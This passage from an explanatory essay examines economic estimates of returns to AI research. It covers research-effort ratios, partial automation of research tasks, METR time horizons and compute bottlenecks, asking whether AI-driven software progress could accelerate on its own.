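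Since a count of papers leaves out the computing that researchers use, Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and spending from 2022 to 2025. With g_E for the growth of computing and g_L for the growth of staff, the calculation is

$$r = \frac{g_A}{\varepsilon_{R,E}\, g_E + (1-\varepsilon_{R,E})\, g_L}$$

The weight ε_{R,E} is the percentage rise in research effort from one percent more computing. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, this weight should equal computing's share of the research budget, which Ho and Whitfill guess is about two thirds. They put the growth of staff at 0.85 a year, the growth of computing at 1.3 and the growth of efficiency at 1.1. These are continuous rates, so 1.1 means that efficiency triples each year. The formula then gives an r of 0.96. If they had counted only staff, the same data would have given an r of 1.3.

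Cunningham and colleagues published the newest estimate in September 2026. They assume that efficiency, staff and experimental computing each triple every year, which makes r equal to one. They describe the whole calculation as very rough, and its inputs are quite uncertain. Estimates of staff growth at the leading laboratories range from a doubling to a tripling each year. If staff doubled and had a weight of one third, r would be 1.14.

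Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, but these figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.96 from OpenAI's accounts. Davidson and Houlden multiply λ/β by the weight of thinking, as opposed to computing, in research, because they want to know what happens when the number of AI researchers grows while the stock of chips stays fixed. If thinking had a weight of one half, for example, their median would correspond to a λ/β of 2.4. They also adjust for AI becoming smarter as well as more numerous.

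Davidson and Houlden's estimate of about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate also follows almost entirely from the range they chose for r. They spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of r between r = 0.4 and r = 3.6, which puts 58 percent of it above r = 1. They acknowledge that guesswork and subjective judgment strongly influence their results.

| Technology | Years of data | Effort counted | r | Range |
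|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy, Bloom and colleagues | 1930–2015 | research spending divided by wages | 0.32 | 0.25 with the fuller method |
| Computer chips, working paper | 1971–2014 | research spending divided by wages | 5 | 2.6 to 7.3, depending on the firms and spending counted |
| Chess, Erdil and colleagues | 2013–2024 | tests run per day | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision, Erdil and colleagues | 2012–2022 | authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
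| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 2022–2025 | OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.99, varying only computing's weight |
| Language models, Cunningham and colleagues | mostly before 2026 | staff and computing at leading laboratories | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.1, varying only the speed of algorithmic progress |

Most of these figures were already dated when they were published. The chip data ended six years before the published article, and the vision data ended two years before the paper that used them. Even the 2026 estimate relies on a 2024 measurement of algorithmic progress, because outsiders have little reliable information about how much computing went into newer models. The estimates are also less independent than they may seem, because Davidson and Houlden, like Eth and Davidson before them, draw heavily on Epoch AI's 2024 work.

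### How measurement errors move the estimate

Because r is a ratio of growth rates, a constant percentage error in either level cancels out. A study that misses half of all researchers every year still gets r right. The estimate is wrong if the number of researchers the study misses grows faster or slower than the number it counts.

**The speed of algorithmic progress.** If analysts overestimate how fast efficiency grows, they overestimate r in the same proportion. Cunningham and colleagues list widely varying estimates. Some cover only pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Others cover the entire process. The table shows the r each would imply if research effort tripled every year.

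| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | pretraining of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times | pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3 times | pretraining | 1.00 |
| 3.5 times | the entire process | 1.14 |
| 10 times | the entire process | 2.10 |

Choosing a different row moves r across almost the whole disputed range, even when the figures for research effort stay the same. The two lowest estimates come from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who argue that some improvements help mainly at large scale. The highest, from Ho (2026), may include gains in later stages of training that the narrower measures leave out. An error in these estimates would make r vary with the benchmark or model size an analyst picks. Erdil and colleagues point out that no single number can fully describe software efficiency, since an improvement may save a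 lot of computing on one problem and very little on another.

The estimate of r depends on who counts as a researcher. In the chip data, counting only Intel's semiconductor research raises the growth of effort from 6.8 to 13.6 percent a year and lowers r from 5 to 2.6. Intel's research grew from a very small base, just 0.4 percent of the industry's total in 1971. OpenAI's staff figures for the years after ChatGPT's release could overstate growth for the same reason. Laboratories also use ideas from universities, where Ho and Whitfill think staff and computing have probably grown more slowly. If so, including universities would lower the growth of effort and raise r.

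A head count may also exaggerate the growth of research effort, and so make r too low, because new hires may contribute less than early employees. Dividing spending by wages partly corrects for this, since less productive researchers tend to earn less. Counting all staff also makes r too low if sales and support teams have grown faster than research teams, and too high if research teams have grown faster.

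There is no fully satisfactory way to draw the boundary. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, for which the historical data are excellent. They gave up because they couldn't work out which research to count, since generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall. Analysts of AI can at least calculate r with both a narrow and a broad boundary to see how much the estimate depends on that choice.

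Measuring research effort only by the number of researchers makes r too high whenever computing has grown faster than staff, because some of the progress also depended on bigger experiments. In the OpenAI figures, r is 1.3 when only researchers are counted and 0.96 when computing is included. Eth and Davidson found that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, but they measured that effort by the number of human researchers, which weakens their conclusion. Even a study that includes computing can overestimate r if it measures computing in dollars, because a dollar buys more computing each year. The clearest sign of this error would be a laboratory that kept hiring without adding chips and then made less progress than expected from its head count.

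**Unsteady progress.** Ho and Whitfill assume that efficiency has grown at a constant rate, but they acknowledge that the evidence for this is weak and that growth may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If it did, simple division underestimates r. In chess, progress slowed, and simple division gave a value of r almost three times too high. Yearly measurements would show whether AI progress has sped up or slowed, but for most kinds of software researchers have only an average over several years.

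All of these estimates come mainly from periods when people did the research, which becomes a problem from about 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave AI labour out of the growth of research effort because it is probably still a small part of total research spending. As that part grows, leaving it out will overstate r.

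Suppose r is exactly one and staff and computing triple each year, but AI labour makes total research effort grow 4.5 times a year. Once progress settles into a steady rate, efficiency also grows 4.5 times a year. An analyst who overlooks the AI labour divides the logarithm of 4.5 by the logarithm of 3 and gets an r of 1.37. If the analyst then multiplies this r by a separate estimate of how much AI adds to research, the same feedback is counted twice. A sudden rise in measured r just after laboratories adopt AI agents would be a warning of this error, because ideas would not have become easier to find.

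The opposite problem arises if returns worsen when effort grows very quickly. Economists developed Jones's equation for inputs that rise by a few percent a year, whereas automated research could multiply them many times over within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do at once, so according to the equation, enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. But they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Trammell argues that the ability to divide up research and recombine the results may limit progress even with millions of AI researchers. An r estimated from human research would then be too high for the period when it matters most. It could also be too low, if smarter researchers are worth far more than additional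 ones.

### Choosing among the estimates

Chess has the best statistical evidence of the software fields. Its efficiency is easy to measure, it has hundreds of data points, and the data show at least some connection between effort and progress. But Stockfish is one program with one goal, and the number of tests, used as the measure of effort, reflects computing more than thought. Contributors may also have run more tests when they had promising ideas, which would bias the estimate, though Erdil and colleagues could not determine in which direction.

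Computer vision has a ten-year record and is closer to today's AI, since its progress after 2012 came from deep learning, the same family of methods that produced language models. But its r of 1.44 is probably too high for total research effort, because counting authors leaves out the growth in computing. Language models are the technology people want to know about, and estimates from laboratory data can include both staff and computing. But the record covers only a few years, and laboratories keep most of the relevant numbers private.

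Chips have the longest and most consistent record, but there is no good reason to think their r of 5, which would settle the matter if it applied to software, does apply. Making transistors smaller is a different problem from making algorithms more efficient, and r varies by a factor of more than 30 even among crops and chips. The chip estimate is more useful for studying what happens when AI helps to design its own hardware. The figure of 0.32 for the whole economy is also a poor guide to AI software, since it averages over industries with very different returns and comes from data that barely show any effect of research.

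For AI software, with both people and computing counted as research effort, a range of about 0.5 to 2 for r is defensible, and values near one have the most direct support. The lower end is two standard errors below the estimate for chess, and the upper end is close to what a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would imply. The range happens to match Eth and Davidson's, although theirs already allows for a limited supply of computing for experiments. Past data therefore do not show whether r is above or below one.

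## Allowing for research tasks that AI cannot yet do

An r near one determines whether acceleration is self-sustaining only in a laboratory where AI does all the research, and no laboratory works that way yet. AI writes code and runs tests, but people still make many of the decisions about what to test. The equation R = KA leaves out this division of labour. It treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak researcher can match any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

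Economists avoid this problem by splitting research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The tasks are substitutes when σ is above one and complements when it is below one. If they are complements, the scarcer task eventually limits total research output.

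### A laboratory with two tasks

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and two equally important tasks, coding and choosing experiments. Before AI, 50 people do each, and total research effort is 100. Then AI takes over the coding, and all 100 people move to choosing experiments. The table gives total research effort for different amounts of AI labour and different values of σ.

| AI coding labour, in researcher equivalents | Research effort at σ = 0.5 | at σ = 1 | at σ = 2 |
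|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 364 | 632 | 866 |
| 10,000 | 396 | 2,000 | 6,050 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 6,325 | 53,212 |

At σ = 0.5, the first hundred AI coders double research effort, but going from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only 10 percent. However much coding AI does, this laboratory's research effort can't exceed 400, because 100 people can choose only so many experiments. The laboratory can raise that limit by hiring more people or by giving AI some of the choosing. If AI learned to do half of the choosing, people would be left with a quarter of the original work, and the limit would rise to 1,600.

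In general, if AI can do a share α of the tasks and σ is below one, research effort always stays below

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where L is the number of human researchers. The ceiling rises without limit as the human share, 1 − α, shrinks toward zero.

### Automating the production of ideas

Aghion and colleagues put tasks of this kind into Jones's equation, with machines of any sort in place of AI labour. They treat σ below one as the natural case. With σ above one, people are not essential to research, and accumulating machines leads to explosive growth even without further automation.

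With σ below one, automating a further batch of tasks once works like the one-off research tool in Jones's theory: as long as β is above zero, it raises the level of technology but not the long-run growth rate. The machines become plentiful, and the people on the remaining tasks set the pace again. This is a version of Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, in which the activities that improve slowly come to dominate the total. (It affects the wider economy too.)

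Growth does rise if automation continues. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks every year. The same people then crowd onto fewer and fewer tasks, so each of those tasks gets more attention. With λ = 1, technology grows at the rate

$$g_A = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{\theta}{1-\sigma} + g_L\right)$$

where g_L is the growth of the human research staff. If θ is 10 percent, σ is 0.5 and β is 1, technology grows by 20 percent a year with no hiring at all, where in Jones's original theory growth would fade. Still, this growth is steady, not accelerating, because θ never changes.

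Once machines do every research task, human labor no longer limits growth. Aghion and colleagues show that if part of the economy's output is then spent on more machines, growth becomes infinite in finite time when β is below one. Automating every task in goods production but not in research leads only to a Type I explosion, in which growth rates stay finite at every date.

Partial automation can also produce a singularity in the borderline case of σ = 1. If machines do half the tasks in both goods production and research, and β is 0.5, growth explodes as long as a one percent rise in the stock of ideas directly raises output by more than half a percent. Whether growth can explode before research is fully automated therefore depends on how easily research tasks substitute for one another, which nobody has measured well.

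Aghion and colleagues give two reasons for caution even where automation goes far. The first is that ideas may run out no matter how capable the searcher is. In their words, AI "wouldn't change what is in the pond". They accept that AI could avoid another reason research gets harder, which is that people need years to learn what others already know. The second reason for caution is that the incentive to innovate could fail. In one of their models, every innovation requires a step done by machines and then one done by people. If the machine step becomes almost instant, each innovation displaces the last one so quickly that paying for the human step is no longer worthwhile, and growth tapers off.

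### Two conditions in place of one

Aghion and colleagues take the pace of automation as given. In AI research, that pace depends on how good AI has become, so a model should include this feedback. Tadepalli's model does, and it separates two ways that AI progress helps research. Progress raises capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work a unit of inference compute gets done on those tasks.

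Both depend on the overall level of AI technology, which Tadepalli writes as A:

$$1-\alpha = A^{-\mu}, \qquad \text{work per chip} \propto A^{\eta}$$

A one percent rise in A cuts the human share of tasks by μ percent and raises the work each chip does by η percent. The numbers of chips and people are fixed. Research effort then feeds into Jones's equation as before, and progress accelerates without outside help only if

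$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \quad\text{and}\quad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

Tadepalli calls r_E the efficiency returns and r_C the capability returns. If η is one, r_E equals λ/β, so the threshold for the software-only loop is still one half of the new test. In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines the pace, so raising only the larger one doesn't speed up progress.

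If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, the laboratory resembles the two-task example at σ = 0.5. AI labour becomes almost free on the tasks AI can do, but the set of tasks that need humans shrinks too slowly, so research effort stays close to the human ceiling. That ceiling doesn't rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Capability gains alone also fail, though this is less obvious. Suppose AI learns to do more and more research tasks but no chip ever does more work. A laboratory with 100 people and chips that do the work of 400 more can never have more than 500 researchers' worth of effort, even if AI can do nearly everything. New abilities let the laboratory spread its chips over more tasks, but they don't add any labour. Efficiency gains do add labour, because they increase the effective number of AI researchers, just as population growth increases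 the number of human researchers in Jones's theory.

The model never reaches full automation, since the human share, 1 − α, keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Acceleration is still possible because it depends on how fast that share shrinks, not on whether it reaches zero. This is useful for measurement, since researchers can look for that speed in today's data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, similarly concludes that tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, although the evidence for this is indirect.

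### From time horizons to a share of tasks

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that records which ones AI can do. Tadepalli therefore infers the growth of capability from time horizons, a measure devised by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks, the horizon of the leading models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 and has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

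Tadepalli converts a horizon into a share of tasks by assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Tadepalli also assumes that the share of research hours spent on tasks longer than T hours is proportional to T^(−k), where k is the tail index. A high k means that long tasks make up little of the work, so a growing horizon soon covers most of it.

Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from the 96 METR tasks that skilled people were timed completing. At that value, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work, because 2^(−1.31) is about 0.40. The fit uses only the 15 tasks longer than four hours, so it is less solid than a sample of 96 suggests. Starting at one hour instead gives a k of 0.52, at which each doubling automates only 30 percent of the remaining work. A separate set of real programming jobs gives a k of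 1.87, at which each doubling automates 73 percent.

On a path of steady growth, the two returns become ratios of growth rates, like r itself:

$$r_E = \frac{g_{\text{efficiency}}}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{k\, s\, g_h}{(1-\sigma)\, g_R}$$

Here g_h is the growth rate of the time horizon and s is the part of that growth due to better software. The rest came from larger training runs, which a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips couldn't repeat. The growth rates in the table are again continuous, so 0.92 means multiplying by about 2.5 each year. The last column gives the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that would disappear if we knew that input exactly.

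| Input | Central value | Range | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency on fixed tasks | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research staff, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Growth of the time horizon, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |
| Software's share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Tail index, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |

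The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency returns (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability returns (0.60 to 8.22). When cumulative research doubles, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling. The ceiling set by human tasks rises about 11-fold. By these estimates, capability is improving much faster than it needs to, and efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold.

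### What the 49 percent means

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Only the capability condition held in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent.

The 49 percent is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the chance of an intelligence explosion. Other reasonable choices would change it a good deal. For example, the efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17 a year, based on the falling price of running models that anyone can download, at a fixed score on a science test. The other three, based on the computing needed for training, are 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09.

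With only the price-based estimate, which is the closest to what the model requires, the efficiency condition would hold in about three quarters of draws, up from 56 percent. Keeping the average but counting computing for experiments as a research input would raise g_R to 1.15 and lower the efficiency returns to 0.80, and the condition would then hold in only about 29 percent of draws. The 49 percent figure also does not account for the chance that the model is wrong.

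The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws, and an error in g_R can't change which is lower, because g_R is the denominator of both.

This is also why efficiency progress accounts for so much of the uncertainty. Capability returns are usually far above one, so even a large error in k or in the time horizon seldom changes the outcome. Efficiency returns are so close to one that a small error often changes the outcome, and the top of the range for efficiency growth is almost five times the bottom. Virtually none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth. Learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24 percent of the uncertainty, and the rest depends on how they combine with efficiency growth.

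Tadepalli concludes that a government that wanted to rule out an explosion could concentrate on slowing efficiency progress, and that at the central estimate, cutting the efficiency returns by about 6 percent would be enough. It follows from the model that slowing efficiency progress would help, but the 6 percent figure is very uncertain, because the required cut ranges from zero at the lower end of the interval to 60 percent at the upper end.

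### Whether longer tasks are harder tasks

The capability estimate assumes that the time a person needs for a task measures how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in step with the logarithm of human time. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

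This matters because the 131-day figure is based partly on progress through easy tasks. In METR's data, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 320 minutes. Nearly half of the doublings between them were below 30 minutes. Excluding all of those as too easy would lower Tadepalli's capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.8, which is still well above one.

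There is also no sign so far that horizons stopped growing once the easy stretch was over. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. But the 95 percent interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks in METR's collection. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest task in Tadepalli's sample took 18.5 hours. The tail index is therefore an extrapolation for the newest models. METR also found that changing the collection of tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

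A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy, with clear goals, automatic scoring and little need for outside context. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

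A gap of this kind doesn't affect Tadepalli's result if it stays the same size, because the formula uses only the horizon's growth rate. Naam's more damaging finding is that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short record, but if the difference in growth rates lasts, the capability returns for real research are lower than 3.45.

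Only a large correction would bring the capability returns below one. Using the lowest tail index, 0.52, gives about 1.4, and so does setting σ to zero, which means that no task can make up for any other. Making both changes together lowers the returns to roughly 0.5.

### Research judgement

Some tasks may remain hard for AI whatever their length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Their update added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress was faster in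 coding, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result.

A single threshold of task length can't represent this pattern. Suppose 5 percent of research is judgement that AI never learns. The human share then stops shrinking at 5 percent, the capability condition eventually fails, and no acceleration can last. How soon this would matter depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling on research effort is 400 times what the human staff could do alone, so a laboratory could accelerate dramatically before it noticed the limit. At σ = 0.2, the ceiling is only about 42 times. No one has directly estimated σ for AI and human research labour, and Tadepalli borrowed the value of 0.61 from a model of the whole economy.

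AI could also become better than people at research judgement, and Tadepalli's model probably understates the feedback from this. An AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that one task. In the model, doing a task brilliantly is equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower price, so the problem of Radford and the students recurs on a smaller scale. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which is prominent in some other forecasts.

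Omitting the computing needed for experiments has the opposite effect. In the model, chips only run AI researchers, who never have to wait for a training run to finish. Tadepalli therefore describes the paper as a theory of what AI labour can contribute, not a complete account of the role of computing.

### Accelerations that stall

Tadepalli's two conditions concern the long run. Two invented cases show that a laboratory that fails one condition can still speed up for quite a while. Both have 100 researchers, with σ = 0.5 and λ = β = 1. In the case with slow capability gains, AI can initially do 80 percent of the tasks and its chips are worth 400 people. In the case with slow efficiency gains, AI can initially do half the tasks and its chips are worth 10,000 people, far more than the laboratory can use well. The table gives the growth rate of A as a multiple of its starting value.

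| Doublings of A | Slow capability gains (r_E = 1.5, r_C = 0.5) | Slow efficiency gains (r_E = 0.8, r_C = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 3.48 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 7.90 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 9.52 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 6.28 |

When capability lags, growth rises by 16 percent and then fades as the tasks that still need humans become the limit. When efficiency lags, growth speeds up more than ninefold before it slows, because each newly automated task puts idle AI labour to work until the chips are fully used. This second pattern deserves attention because efficiency is the weaker of the two in most of Tadepalli's draws. Someone observing a laboratory partway through it would see rapid, accelerating progress, even though the laboratory had never met the conditions for sustaining that progress.

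Growth spurts from uneven help with algorithms stall too, and Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that shows when. Call the efficiency of the one process that AI improves A₂, and let p be the percentage rise in overall efficiency from a one percent rise in A₂. Overall progress accelerates if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A}_2,A_2} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A}_2,C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A}\;p + \frac{d\ln p}{d\ln A_2} > 1$$

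The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries, and the second is the loop through capability, which p now weakens. The last term is new, and it is negative if p falls as A₂ rises.

When the total computing is the sum of what the two processes use, p is the share that the improving process still uses, and the last term equals −(1 − p). If the direct effect is 0.6, the capability loop is 1.5 before the weakening, and the improving process starts with 90 percent of the computing, the sum is 1.85, far above the threshold. As that process improves, p falls, and the sum reaches one when p is 56 percent. Overall efficiency has then risen 4.4 times. If the other process stays unchanged, efficiency can keep rising toward ten times its starting level, but ever more slowly. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording which kinds of algorithm AI-assisted research is improving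 most.

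## Checking whether compute or data limits research

Even an AI that could do every research task would need chips to test its ideas. Researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a change to an algorithm will help, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If a laboratory's AI labour grew to the equivalent of a million researchers while its stock of chips stayed the same, most of them might be left waiting for chips to run their experiments.

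A laboratory uses its chips in three ways: inference compute (K) runs the AI researchers, experimental compute (E) runs their tests, and training compute (T) produces the finished model. Tadepalli's two conditions involve only K. The worry that researchers will have to wait to run tests concerns E, and a separate argument from the history of language models concerns T. A fixed stock of chips has to cover all three uses, so each extra AI researcher leaves fewer chips for experiments.

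### Where research computing goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About 10 percent of that paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments in a broad sense, including basic research, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which is training material that AI generates.

The estimate is rough. The spending total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of about $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

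Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the companies' stock-market filings to estimate that final training runs made up 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

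Laboratories clearly find experiments worth paying for, but the spending shares don't show whether anything could replace those experiments. A laboratory might spend this much because good research is impossible without experiments, or because chips are easier to get than excellent researchers. In the second case, abundant AI labour would let the laboratory get by with fewer experiments.

### A hundred times the labour on the same chips

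The elasticity of substitution, σ, distinguishes these cases. Here it measures how easily research labour, human or AI, can substitute for experimental compute, rather than how easily one research task can substitute for another, as in the last section. The table shows how research effort changes if labour grows while experimental compute stays fixed, with the two inputs weighted equally.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
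|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

If σ is below one, research effort has a ceiling, however much labour is added. At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour only about doubles research effort, while at σ = 2 the same increase raises it 30-fold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this changes the threshold when AI can replace human researchers and all chips are fixed. If σ is above one, progress accelerates when r is above one, as in the software-only loop. If σ is below one, progress accelerates only if β is negative, as with a fixed human staff, which they consider fairly implausible.

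The borderline case, σ = 1, is more demanding than the table suggests. Extra labour can raise research effort without limit, but less than proportionally, so acceleration sustains itself only if r exceeds one divided by labour's weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts that weight at about a third, so r would have to exceed 3, and none of the values between 0.5 and 2 would be enough.

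Economists' estimates of σ for labour and equipment in other industries are mostly below one, with 0.7 often cited for American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such figures are a poor guide to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. They also imply that unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers could make AI progress only a few times faster. Forethought finds that hard to believe, since such researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early.

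Forethought favours a σ of roughly 0.83 to 1. At those values, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 6 to 10, so the shortage of chips makes little difference at first and a great deal later. The range for σ is based on judgement about what superhuman researchers could do, since nobody has observed any. Even after allowing for the shortage, Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

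The most important reply to the objection is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past. When an algorithm needs half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many tests on models of a given ability. If both AI labour and the number of useful experiments grow in step with A, so does research effort, and the threshold returns to r = 1 whatever the value of σ.

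Sceptics answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. A laboratory can run roughly E/T of those, and better algorithms don't change this ratio. Forethought responds that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but weaker if the larger training runs produced much of the measured progress.

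Much therefore depends on whether improvements found in small models also work in large ones. Josephson calls this a key crux of the debate in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*. Tests on small models might also miss improvements that work only in large ones. According to Epoch AI, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would plausibly have been a waste of time, so a laboratory that tested only small models could have dismissed the method.

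### Four laboratories, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what AI companies bought. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, and their regressions use 27 yearly observations. They infer σ from how companies respond to price changes. If wages rise by one percent relative to the price of computing, σ is above one if companies respond by raising computing per employee by more than one percent, and below one if they raise it by less.

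Two versions of the equation give different estimates of σ. In the first, research effort depends on staff and total experimental compute. The estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that labour could easily replace compute. In the second, research effort depends on staff and the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs. The estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

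The answers differ because a unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while training runs grew so quickly that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies bought far more computing per employee, as one would expect if it could replace labour, but they also kept paying for near-frontier experiments.

One result favours the second version. If only total computing mattered, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have left σ at about 2.58, but it fell to around zero. However, the data for the second version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

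The estimates would not change if the true ratio were different but constant, but a ratio that shifted over time could badly distort the second estimate, because the number of near-frontier experiments depends on it. The ratio does seem to shift. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI's research computing budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

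Assuming that E is always a third of T causes another problem. Once the regression accounts for T, prices can explain only the number of staff. A σ near zero may therefore mean only that companies' hiring had little to do with the price of chips.

The first version's estimate is less secure than its small standard error suggests. Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different years, companies and price measures, and describe the results as qualitatively similar. σ ranged from 0.89 to 2.77 in the first version and from −0.77 to 0.13 in the second. But the 0.89 estimate, which came from a different way of calculating computing prices, is below one and, with equal weights, would cap research effort at roughly 300 times its starting level. The staff figures also include people outside research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. With so few companies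 and such rough data, the study can't establish whether AI research is on the favourable side of σ = 1.

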